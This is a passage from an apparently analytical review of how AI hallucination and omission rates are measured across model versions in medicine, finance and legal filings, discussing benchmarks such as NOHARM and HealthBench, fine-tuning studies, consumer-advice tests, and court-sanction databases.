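For a simple urinary infection, failing to recommend an antibiotic would be an error of omission, and prescribing opioids would be an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. An automated grader then matched each model's plan to the list. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.80 and 0.78, respectively).

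In the 2026 revision of the study, Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references. The systems' plans contained potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems.

These proportions limit how much a lower hallucination rate can improve safety. Suppose a model makes ten severe errors in 100 cases, eight by omission and two by recommending something harmful. A new version that halved the harmful recommendations would still make nine severe errors. A hospital that checked only for false statements would miss most of the severe errors.

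NOHARM probably overstates some omissions. Its grader often marks an action as missing if the plan only implies it, and many of the omissions involved counseling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without a reminder. Asking for a complete plan improved the general-purpose models' scores, so a hospital could reduce omissions by changing the prompt without changing the model version. Wu and colleagues warn that their rates describe a chosen set of cases and are not rates of harm to real patients.

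The benchmark's 1,100 items also carry only about as much information as 120 to 180 independent cases, given the correlations that Wu and colleagues report. The total includes ten variants of each case with irrelevant details changed, and a model that fails a case tends to fail its variants too.

Omissions accounted for a larger share of severe errors in weaker models than in stronger ones, where harmful recommendations made up more of the total. The scoring partly explains this, since a model that omits less scores higher. But if the pattern also holds between versions, doctors who upgrade would have fewer omissions to correct and would need to focus more on the actions the model recommends.

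NOHARM's published results don't yet show a clean trend over time. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports figures from the first version of the study: 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best single model, and 14.5 for GPT-5. Cytel's *The Medical AI Superintelligence Test and NOHARM* adds that a model's safety had little correlation with how recent it was. The best result in the revised study is 2.9, but this doesn't show an improvement from 11.8, because the revision counts cases with at least one severe error rather than total severe errors. It also uses a newer grader and includes different systems.

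*IatroBench* (2026) also scored harm from omission and commission separately, and omission harm was higher for all six models it tested. Two of the models swap places in the ranking depending on which score is used.

| | Commission harm | Omission harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.09 | 1.13 |
| Mistral Large | 0.61 | 0.86 |

GPT-5.2 gave less harmful advice than Mistral, but Mistral left out less. A Claude Opus model, not clinicians, assigned these scores. Opus was also one of the six models scored and received the best omission score.

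Some tests can't detect omissions because the cases contain nothing for the model to miss. In the prescription study by Liu and colleagues, the prompt told the model to check for drug interactions, but none of the 213 prescriptions contained a clinically significant one, so the study couldn't measure how often the model would miss one.

Few tests cover the newest models. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a self-published safety benchmark, scored 20 models on 900 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 73.5 points, but the benchmark could not distinguish it from the next four models, which included GPT-6 Astra (68.8) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (68.5). The lowest score was −116.6, for the much older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which scored below a rule of escalating every patient.

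### HealthBench

OpenAI's main medical tests, HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, use rubrics that physicians helped write. HealthBench covers general health conversations, and the Professional version covers tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*, the rubrics assess accuracy, safety, communication, completeness, awareness of context and whether the model sends people to a doctor when it should.

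A rubric lists criteria for what an answer should or shouldn't do, each worth a number of points. An automated grader marks which criteria the answer meets, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum. This invented rubric is for a parent's question about a child with a fever and a stiff neck.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises emergency care | +8 | 8 | 8 |
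| Asks about age and other symptoms | +6 | 6 | 0 |
| Explains what to watch for on the way | +6 | 6 | 0 |
| States an unsafe dose of a fever medicine | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Score | out of 20 | 15 (75%) | 8 (40%) |

Answer A scores much higher than Answer B, even though only Answer A contains a dangerous false statement. A false statement that the rubric's writers hadn't anticipated might not lower the score. A rubric score is therefore not a hallucination rate, and a four-point gain doesn't mean that the error rate fell by four percentage points.

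Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, so OpenAI adjusts for length. On HealthBench Professional, the formula is:

adjusted score = score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

An answer shorter than 2,000 characters gains points by the same formula. These are the averages that OpenAI gives for three successive models:

| HealthBench Professional | Score before adjustment | Average length (characters) | Adjusted score |
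|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gained 8.7 points over GPT-5.5, of which 1.8 came from writing shorter answers. Astra gained a further 4.2 points, almost none of which came from answer length. The length adjustment discourages padding, but it applies equally to useful and unnecessary text, so a version that dropped a useful warning could regain some of the lost points for being shorter.

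Astra's score of 64.7 is a corrected figure. At launch, the AI software company Vellum listed it as 63.4. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI corrected the misconfigured test, which raised Astra's lead over Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2. A reader comparing launch coverage with the current system card could mistake the difference for an improvement in the model.

A newer version can score lower than the one it replaces. Vellum lists Claude Fable 5 at 60.9 and Fable 5.1 at 56.6. The total doesn't show whether Fable 5.1 made more false statements, left more out or lost points for something else, such as communication.

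The product around a model can affect its score more than the model's version does. Wizwand's leaderboard *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* lists GPT-5 at 46.2, GPT-5.2 at 45.9 and GPT-5.4 at 48.1. Inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for doctors, GPT-5.4 scored 59, a gain of 10.9 points. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 was 1.9 points.

OpenAI deliberately made the Professional test hard. It selected the examples from a pool of 15,079, and those that were difficult for its recent models are about 3.5 times as common in the test as in the pool, according to the benchmark's abstract as reposted by Wizwand. About a third of the examples come from physicians who were trying to make models fail. As with other tests built around older models' failures, this selection may favor newer OpenAI models.

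On the original HealthBench, the three models scored 56.5, 57.0 and 58.3. OpenAI thinks this test is close to its noise ceiling, where remaining differences reflect inconsistent grading more than better answers. *Grading Dimensions*, a review of medical benchmarks, points out that HealthBench relies on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade competitors' models, and that nobody has linked HealthBench scores to patient outcomes.

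### What can be pooled

Combining these studies into one hallucination rate for medicine would make little sense, even for a single model, because the average would not describe any one task. GPT-5's rate was 18% on the anesthesiology diploma and 0%, 10% or 40% for radiation treatment plans, depending on how many raters had to agree.

Rates can shift just as much within one research project. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) tested models on 50 questions about a German guideline for mouth cancer. Experts scored the answers in the first round. In a later round, an automated grader checked the models again, with and without the guideline's text.

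| Answers with a hallucination, no guideline supplied | First round (experts) | Later round (automated grader) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1.3% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.0% | 26% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.3% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0% | 58% |

Experts also scored the later round and found hallucinations in 16.5% of all its answers, compared with the grader's 18.2%, so a harsher grader alone does not explain the higher rate. The experts' own standard had probably changed, or the models' new answers were worse. Comparing a model's rate from the first round with its successor's from the later one would have made the successor look much worse, even though it might not have been.

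Comparisons within a round are much safer. In the later round, supplying passages from the guideline cut hallucinations from 42% to 4% of answers across five models, by the automated grader's count. On 25 new questions, the rate fell from 32% to 1%. Liu and colleagues found a similar fall, from 19.7% to 4.7% of prescriptions, when they gave their model the drugs' package inserts. The absolute rates differ, but in both studies reference text cut the hallucination rate by at least three-quarters. A reviewer could reasonably pool these reductions.

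The experts' scores are weaker evidence for that effect because the experts may have been more lenient with answers that had used the guideline. Vollmer and colleagues removed citations to hide which answers these were, but the experts still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time.

There is almost no data to pool on changes between model versions. Among the studies here in which clinicians counted hallucinations, only the one on radiation incidents compared an older and a newer model from the same developer, and it had 19 cases. The evidence on omissions is broader. NOHARM, *IatroBench*, the stroke study and Cao and colleagues' study all found that omissions were more frequent or did more harm than false or harmful statements. Their scales differ too much to average, but because all four agree, the pattern is unlikely to come from one study's definitions.

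Researchers could publish every rater's label for every answer, along with the type and severity of each error, so that others can pool the results later. Dinç and colleagues reported how many doctors flagged each plan, so readers can calculate the rate under three different rules. If a study published labels like these for two model versions tested on the same cases, a hospital could apply its own definition of a hallucination and count the severe errors and omissions that the upgrade introduced.

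## Financial answers checked against filings and rules

Many financial questions have one correct answer, which a checker can look up in a company's accounts or work out from the tax rules. Marking these answers takes less judgment than marking a treatment plan. But a wrong figure usually looks as believable as the right one, and advice can do harm even if all its figures are correct.

### How plausible false figures arise

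Models make at least four kinds of error on financial questions.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Misreading a filing | Taking revenue from the wrong year's column |
| Miscalculating | Making an investment's value after fees $14 too low |
| Misapplying a rule | Saying that graduates who move abroad can stop repaying student loans |
| Leaving out a material risk | Not mentioning the tax on a lottery win |

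The last three examples are real mistakes by ChatGPT or Claude, from studies described below. A hallucination rate would count misread figures, miscalculations and misapplied rules, but normally not omitted risks.

A number in a filing is easy to misread because its meaning depends on its column, unit and sign. Suppose a company's annual report contains this table, in which parentheses mark a loss.

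| Thousands of dollars | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 440,000 | 400,000 |
| Net income (loss) | (8,800) | 12,000 |

A model could go wrong in three ways without inventing a single number.

| Mistake | Correct statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps the years | Revenue rose 10% | Revenue fell 9.1% |
| Misses the unit | The company lost $8.8 million | The company lost $8,800 |
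| Misses the parentheses | The company lost 2 cents per dollar of revenue | The company earned 2 cents per dollar of revenue |

None of the false statements looks absurd on its own. Software that only searched the filing for each figure would accept the $8,800 loss, because 8,800 is in the table. An accountant therefore has to check the year, unit and sign as well as the digits.

### Questions about company filings

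The startup Patronus AI released FinanceBench, an early test of this kind, in November 2023. According to Fortune (2023), Patronus gave models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic varying amounts of text from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and asked them 150 questions. The Decoder reported that the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, answered 79% correctly when its prompt included almost the entire filing.

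GPT-4 Turbo answered 79% of the FinanceBench questions correctly. The remaining 21% counts both wrong answers and unanswered questions, so it is only an upper limit on how often the model answered wrongly. With 150 questions, the margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points. Newer models have long since replaced the ones Patronus tested, so the result is mainly useful as a starting point.

The University of St. Gallen describes a larger benchmark, Financial Touchstone, with 2,878 questions and answers about 480 international annual reports. Models were good at interpreting information but poor at searching for it. If a search tool retrieves last year's report, a model can read the revenue line correctly and still give the wrong year's figure. Upgrading the model may not fix errors that come from the search tool.

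### A low rate with a narrow definition

DDR-Bench, a test of open-ended data analysis, reports much lower hallucination rates on company filings. It gives a model a database and two tools to query it, but no question to answer. In the filings task, the model explores the financial statements of 100 US companies, decides what to investigate and writes up its findings.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hunt Instead of Wait*, checked a sample of 1,850 findings from ten models on this task and two others. For company filings, hallucination rates ranged from 0% for GPT-5.2 to 8% for Qwen3-Next. The researchers write that every rate was below 5%, but in their table four models exceed 5% on filings.

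The rates are low partly because DDR-Bench counts a finding as a hallucination only if it contains a true fact that the model could not have inferred from the data it was given. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether models were using memorized facts about well-known companies. In one common type of hallucination, a model attributed a change in a company's finances to a real acquisition that the data didn't mention.

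This definition counts citing a real acquisition as a hallucination, but not inventing an acquisition or giving a false revenue figure. GPT-5.2's rate of 0% therefore doesn't measure how many of its figures were wrong. The sample was also small. If Liu and colleagues divided it evenly, they checked about 62 findings per model in each task, and zero hallucinations in 62 findings is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%.

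The hallucination rate doesn't include misreadings of the data, which the paper covers separately. Liu and colleagues examined 206 facts that models had failed to establish across the three tasks, and attributed 58% of the failures to not exploring the data enough. In some of the others, the model misinterpreted what it had found, for instance by taking a downward trend for an upward one, which an investor would consider a serious error.

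DDR-Bench's accuracy score measures the share of facts on a checklist that the model's findings support. On company filings, GPT-5.2 scored higher than GPT-5.1 for the findings it noted along the way (45% against 37%) but lower for its final reports (41% against 44%). Liu and colleagues give no hallucination rate for GPT-5.1, so their results can't show whether GPT-5.2 hallucinated less.

### Training a model on financial text

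A firm can make a model write like a financial analyst by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on financial text. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, found that this can make the model invent far more figures. They sorted the invented figures into three levels by how software would detect them.

| Level | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | "USD 1.3 billion" | Search for amounts of money |
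| Covert and explicit | "3.3 billion" | Extract each number and look for it in the source |
| Covert and implicit | "maintained stable debt levels" | Compare the meaning with the source |

These levels don't measure harm or how hard an error is for a person to spot. An analyst could check "3.3 billion" as easily as the same number with a currency in front of it.

Li and Liu compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the original, one with extra training on financial writing, and one with that training plus training on financial questions and calculations. Each version summarized the same 160 synthetic texts and 80 excerpts from real annual reports. Half of the 240 texts contained no absolute amounts, so any sum of money in their summaries must have been invented.

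| Summaries flagged for an overt invention | Original | Financial writing | Writing, questions and calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text, no amounts | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Real excerpt, no amounts | 2.5% | 90% | 70% |
| Synthetic text with amounts | 0% | 58.8% | 95% |
| Real excerpt with amounts | 35% | 90% | 85% |

The original model's 35% consists of false alarms, in which the software flagged figures that the model had copied correctly from the excerpts. The software may also have overstated the other two rates in that row. The results for texts without amounts don't have this problem and clearly show the damage.

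Across all 240 texts, the rate of overt inventions was 5.4% for the original model, 82.5% after training on financial writing and 90.8% after the additional training. Li and Liu's McNemar test results imply that training on financial writing introduced an overt invention in 187 summaries and removed one from only 2.

Li and Liu attribute the invented figures to what they call template injection, in which the fine-tuned models learned that financial summaries normally include revenue, growth and cash flow, and supplied these whether or not the source did. One excerpt reported only that Nvidia's data center revenue had grown by 142%. The version trained on financial writing produced a summary with revenue of $1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of $1,038 million. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of that version's summaries.

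The third version put "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries. An analyst reading one of them would have no reason to suspect the number, but someone comparing ten summaries of different companies would probably notice the repetition.

Li and Liu also conclude that training on calculations makes hallucination worse, but their evidence for this is weaker because the overall increase from 82.5% to 90.8% comes entirely from synthetic texts. On the 80 real excerpts, the rate fell from 90% to about 78%. The paper's abstract gives 98% for the third version, which is close to that version's rate on the synthetic texts alone.

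To try to rule out the amount of training as the cause, Li and Liu trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing, as many examples as the third version was trained on. Its overt rate was 64.6%. But this version often got stuck repeating one sentence, which left it less room to invent anything, so its low rate exaggerates the effect of adding questions and calculations.

Fine-tuning did improve other skills. On a scale of 1 to 5, the model's score for extracting key points rose from 3.8 to 4.9 after training on financial writing, but its score for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6, a decline that a bank testing only extraction would have missed. A version trained only on calculations got 32% of 50 problems right to within 1%, but only 6% exactly right. The original model got none right to within 1%.

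After fine-tuning, larger models may keep more of their tendency to leave out unsupported figures, and different training text would produce different templates. Still, a firm that buys a financial product built on a well-tested model can't assume that the model's original hallucination rate applies to the product. The firm could check by asking the product to summarize a text with no figures and seeing whether the summary contains any.

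### Saturn's test of consumer questions

In September 2026, Saturn, a UK financial technology company that sells AI software to financial advice firms, published *Artificial Authority* (2026), a widely reported study of the advice that chatbots give consumers. According to its summary, Saturn's own team put 121 questions to 18 popular models, which made mistakes 57% of the time. Saturn has campaigned for the UK regulator to oversee AI-generated advice, and Chen (2026) points out in *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* that the company has a commercial stake in that outcome.

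Saturn asked every question five times and passed an answer only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) gives the fullest account of this scoring. Saturn's headline figure of 57% is an average over 17 models and excludes a retired model.

| | Wrong or incomplete answers |
|---|---|
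| All questions | 57% |
| Easiest questions, with no calculation | 46% |
| Hard questions, with several tax rules and exact figures | 88% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 (reasoning), the best model | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst free model | 82% |

On the hard questions, some models failed 99% of the time, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026). Claude Opus 5 failed 67% of the time.

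If an answer must include every required item to pass, even a model that gets most items right will fail many questions. Suppose a model supplies each required item correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would pass 43% of questions that required eight items (0.9⁸) and 12% of questions that required 20 (0.9²⁰). These figures happen to match Saturn's pass rates for all questions and for hard ones, respectively. The real questions may have required fewer items, but part of the gap between easy and hard questions could come from the number of items required.

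The 57% therefore measures accuracy and completeness together, so the hallucination rate must be lower. Randall reports the share of failures in each of four categories, so each category's share of all answers can be calculated.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21.1% |
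| Fabricated rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Out-of-date guidance | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Everything else | 36.1% | 20.6% |

If each failed answer had one label and the incomplete answers contained nothing false, about 5% to 25% of all answers contained a false statement. The range is wide because the last row could include both miscalculations and missing risk warnings.

Chen reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave pension advice that could have led to a £17,500 tax charge, and that a Gemini model wrongly told a borrower that a mortgage payment holiday would not affect their credit score. The invented student loan rule also came from this study. A test by the consumer organization Which? found that every AI tool it tried made repeated factual errors, such as getting the allowance for ISAs (tax-free savings accounts) wrong, and that many gave incomplete advice.

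Saturn had good reason to count omissions, but its 57% is not comparable with a developer's hallucination rate. For example, OpenAI's rate of below 1% for GPT-5.2 on finance and tax covers typical ChatGPT prompts and excludes missing warnings.

Saturn's results are only weak evidence of change between versions. Newer models generally did better than older ones, according to 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese news article that cites the Financial Times, but the article gives no figures for this comparison. The newer models may also have been the paid ones, or the ones with more reasoning turned on, which could explain their better results. Small differences between models would mean little, because with 121 questions the margin of error on Opus 5's 61% pass rate could be almost nine percentage points, even with five runs of each question.

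### The same cases on three versions of ChatGPT

The closest thing finance has to an expert-judged series across model versions uses 21 invented cases about people with money problems. Researchers first gave the cases to ChatGPT-3.5. Schlosky and Raskie (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Financial Advisor*, repeated all 21 with ChatGPT-4o and seven with ChatGPT-5. They used both the original prompts and an enhanced version that told ChatGPT it was a competent, ethical adviser with a robust understanding of tax law. Raskie, a certified financial planner, evaluated the advice.

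The calculations improved most. When asked for the value of an investment in a fund that charges its fee at purchase, ChatGPT-5 answered $184,898, and the correct figure was $184,912.23. ChatGPT-4o's answer was much further off. In a retirement problem with a correct answer of $400,244.52, ChatGPT-5 gave $400,246 with one prompt and $400,265 with the other. All three ChatGPT-5 answers would pass a test that allowed an error of 1% but fail one that required an exact match.

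Omissions were more persistent. In another case, a grandson makes $5 million for his 90-year-old grandfather by trading options and receives $1 million of it as a gift. Neither ChatGPT-4o nor ChatGPT-5 discussed capital gains tax or gift tax. In the lottery case, ChatGPT-4o ignored tax with the original prompt but mentioned it with the enhanced one. Whether ChatGPT-4o mentioned the tax therefore depended on how the client phrased the question, and a client who doesn't know about a tax is unlikely to ask about it.

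Newer versions also gave advice that contradicted itself. In one example, a couple finds $500,000 in the walls of their house, keeps $50,000 for emergencies and invests the rest. ChatGPT-5 warned them to establish that they legally owned the money, which ChatGPT-4o had not made clear. With the enhanced prompt, it also told them to set aside 35% to 40% for tax, or at least $175,000. Yet it praised them for investing $450,000, which left $50,000. Each statement might pass a check on its own, but the couple couldn't follow the tax advice without withdrawing part of the investment.

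At least one answer got worse in Gies College of Business' *From ChatGPT-3.5 to 4.0* (2026). Asked about a salesman who had secretly added 0.25% to his invoices for 25 years, ChatGPT-3.5 answered unequivocally that this was illegal, while the newer version answered only that it "could be considered embezzlement". The softer wording may have come from the enhanced prompt, which asked for empathy, rather than from the new model.

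These cases suggest that ChatGPT's financial errors shifted from arithmetic toward missing or inconsistent advice, but the evidence is thin. Schlosky and Raskie deliberately gave no numerical scores. They chose the seven cases for ChatGPT-5 because ChatGPT-4o had done poorly on them, which favors the newer version. Even so, they conclude cautiously that ChatGPT-5 was more accurate with numbers but that the quality of its advice was largely the same.

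None of these studies offers a comparison for finance like the one in law, where Liu, Stammbach and Henderson counted false citations from eight successive ChatGPT models. Medicine has a similar gap. Saturn could begin to fill the gap in finance by asking each new release the same questions and publishing separate figures for false statements and omissions.

Tax questions need extra care in such a series because the correct answers change. Suppose 20 of the 121 questions depend on figures that the government revises each April. A model trained after April could gain up to 17 percentage points over its predecessor just because its training data included the new figures, then lose that gain when the figures change the next year. Reporting the other 101 questions separately would show whether the model had become more reliable. Questions about old filings avoid this problem because a past year's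 revenue rarely changes, but their answers are more likely to be in the training data.

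## Errors found in court filings, reports and clinics

Court decisions, refunds and audits show which AI errors professionals miss and what the consequences are. They are much weaker evidence on whether a new model version hallucinates less, because they rarely identify the version and they exclude all the documents in which nobody found a mistake.

### The court-case database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions about AI errors in 2025 because he could find little data on them. His collection held 2,334 decisions on November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

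Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated content. Charlotin leaves out mere accusations, though he includes some decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed, and he doesn't try to cover every fake citation. Each entry gives the court, date, party, AI tool, penalty and type of error, such as fabricated cases, false quotations or misrepresented cases.

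Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in the database in October 2026. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyer entries recorded a professional sanction, so the database as a whole is not a list of sanctions. Voss reported 1,598 US cases by June, but that must be the worldwide figure, since the US total was still lower in October.

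| Date | Decisions in the database | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| December 29, 2025 | 712 | |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

The first figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), which attributes about 90% of those decisions to 2025. Growth has since slowed. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the slowdown.

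The recent quarters are probably incomplete, however. The four figures add up to 1,390, but the database grew by 1,622 over roughly the same period, so the quarters presumably go by the date of the decision, not the date Charlotin added it. If so, about 944 entries date from before 2026. He had found 712 of them by the end of December, so he has added about a third more since then. A similar addition would raise the third quarter's 376 to about 500, more than the first quarter has now. The first quarter may grow too, but Charlotin has had longer to find its decisions.

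### From the tool to the sanction

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, two lawyers represented a man who had sued the airline Avianca over an injury. They used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist and included invented quotations.

Avianca's lawyers and the court challenged the citations. The plaintiff's two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Charlotin lists the tool as ChatGPT, with no version.

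A more recent Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, led to the largest penalty for a US lawyer in the database, $110,204.38. Voss describes 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. According to Vaquill, the lawyers tried to fix the problem by deleting the fake cases but kept the statements of law that relied on them, and the court called this a coverup. The edited text resembles the Westlaw answers that stated a rule from an overruled case without citing it.

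### The missing version

Records usually don't identify the tool, let alone the version. Of the 587 US lawyer entries, Vaquill found that 321 listed the tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified". Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* quotes Charlotin as explaining that "implied" means the court suspected AI but nobody admitted using it. Only 117 entries named a tool. About 57 of these mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 mentioned Claude, and 30 to 40 mentioned a product for lawyers.

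An entry that names ChatGPT without giving a date and subscription plan is of little use, because it could refer to any of several models with very different error rates. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested eight successive free ChatGPT models and found false citation rates ranging from about 25% to just over 1%.

Lawyers may not know which model produced an error in their filings. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, which a US appeals court decided in February 2026, a lawyer named two legal research products, Casetext and vLex, among her sources. The court fined her $2,500 without determining which product had produced the errors. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a post on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution, quotes a Guardian report about a senior Crown prosecutor who cited an invented case in the High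 Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer in an internet search, and someone who copies such an answer is unlikely to know which model wrote it.

### Deloitte's refund

One well-known error in consulting involved a named model. According to 張 (2026), in the Taiwanese news commentary *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎*, Deloitte's Australian branch used GPT-4o for a report to the Australian government that contained an invented court judgment and invented research citations. 張 implies that Deloitte refunded the full fee of A$440,000, but a news report that Willison quotes describes the refund as partial.

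Knowing which model wrote a report isn't enough to work out the model's error rate. The best GPT-4o version that Liu and colleagues tested had a false citation rate of 1.23%. Even at that rate, a report with 100 citations would have a 71% chance of containing at least one false citation, if the errors were independent. A single report with a false citation therefore doesn't show that a model is worse than others.

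張 reports that GPTZero, which makes AI detection software, checked all 45 citations in a KPMG report on AI agents and found that only five pointed correctly to their source. KPMG withdrew the report. Because the total number of citations is known, an error rate can be calculated, but only for this one document. 張's commentary doesn't name a model.

### Medical scribes in Ontario

AI scribes record a medical visit and draft the clinical note. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed how the province approved 20 vendors of these systems. Each vendor had received the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals had compared the resulting notes with what the speakers said.

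| Error in at least one of the two notes | Vendors |
|---|---|
| Added something that nobody had said | 9 of 20 |
| Recorded the wrong drug | 12 of 20 |
| Missed key details about mental health | 17 of 20 |

One invented statement was that the doctor had found no masses, which could discourage a later doctor from looking for one. The province approved all 20 vendors anyway. Accuracy counted for only 4% of the score, and a vendor could have scored zero on it and still passed.

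Two notes per vendor are too few to tell good scribes from bad ones. If every scribe hallucinated in 26% of its notes, about nine of the 20 would, on average, do so at least once in two notes (1 − 0.74² = 45%), so the other 11 could be no more accurate than the rest. Vendors also produced the notes offline, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

The province tested the scribes before its purchasing arrangement began in April 2025, and the audit came out in May 2026. Vendors may well have changed their models in between. The results are numbers of vendors and don't identify model versions, so they can't show whether current scribes are better or worse than the ones tested.

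The audit is also a review of test results, but OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026) lists it in a monitor of AI incidents, citing errors in testing and "some actual use". A count of entries in that monitor would therefore mix simulated patients with real ones.

There is little data on harm to real patients. The Slop, a news site, reports that about 5,000 Ontario physicians use AI scribes and that the health ministry knows of no reports of harm. A ministry spokesperson said that physicians must review every note, but the auditor found that the software did not make them confirm that they had. If a scribe put the wrong drug in a note, the error could go unnoticed or the clinic could blame the doctor's memory, and in either case no one would report the scribe.

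### Why errors can rise while error rates fall

The number of errors is the number of documents multiplied by the average number of errors per document. If, for example, the number of documents grows fivefold while the error rate per document halves, the number of errors grows 2.5-fold (5 × 0.5). Recorded errors can rise even faster if people also get better at spotting them.

| | First year | Second year |
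|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Share with a false citation | 2% | 1% |
| Filings with a false citation | 200 | 500 |
| Share of those that a court discusses | 5% | 10% |
| Recorded cases | 10 | 50 |

The record grows fivefold even though the model has become twice as reliable. Nobody knows the real figures for most of these rows, but use has clearly grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which the share of law firms' summer associates who use AI on the job rose from 80% to 96% in a year. People without lawyers are also filing more. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (MIT Technology Review, 2026) describes a study of 4.5 million US federal civil cases in which the share of lawsuits from such people rose from 11% in 2022 to 16.8% in 2025. One judge attributes the increase partly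 to AI.

Some charts make the problem look worse by using running totals. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson show the cumulative number of court cases, which cannot fall even in a year with fewer new cases than the year before.

The decline in 2026 is equally hard to interpret, because it might reflect better models or more lawyers checking their citations before filing. Hicks describes free software that matches citations against more than 18 million in the CourtListener database. A firm that used it would remove most invented cases from its briefs, even if its model kept inventing them at the same rate.

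*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, divides the number of documented US cases with hallucinations by the roughly 40 million cases filed in the country since the start of 2023 and gets about 0.002%. Most of those 40 million cases may have involved no AI. If AI helped write filings in only 1% of them, the rate among those cases would be about 0.2%. Clio acknowledges that the true number of errors is also almost certainly higher, because the documented cases include only errors that somebody caught.

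### Detection and delay

A false citation enters Charlotin's database only if someone notices it, a court discusses it and Charlotin finds the decision. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the plaintiff's lawyer noticed six nonexistent cases in the opening brief. In its reply, the other side admitted a serious error but cited more fake cases, and the total reached 23.

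Courts can also miss such errors. Belanger (2025) reports in *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* that a Georgia judge sided with a party that had apparently relied on invented cases. An appeals court later vacated the order. If nobody had appealed, the error would probably not have been recorded.

Finding the decisions depends on details unrelated to AI. A University of North Carolina law librarian's automatic alert for these cases stopped working when Westlaw reworded its warning label, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A researcher who relied on that alert would have seen a sudden apparent fall in errors.

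People who compile these cases also use different rules for what to count. In the UK, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 entries in October, including disputed ones and false citations that AI may not have produced. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 affected cases in 2026. Its count covers AI-written witness statements as well as fictitious law.

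Decisions can come months after the faulty filing, which makes it harder to work out which model version produced the errors. If a court ruled in mid-October 2026 on a brief written with chat-latest in early May, OpenAI would have updated the model four times in between.

### What passes review and what it costs

These records contain errors that a professional accepted, which tests can't measure. A benchmark counts every false citation equally, whether or not a lawyer would have caught it. Each lawyer entry in the database concerns material that a lawyer read and trusted, or never checked.

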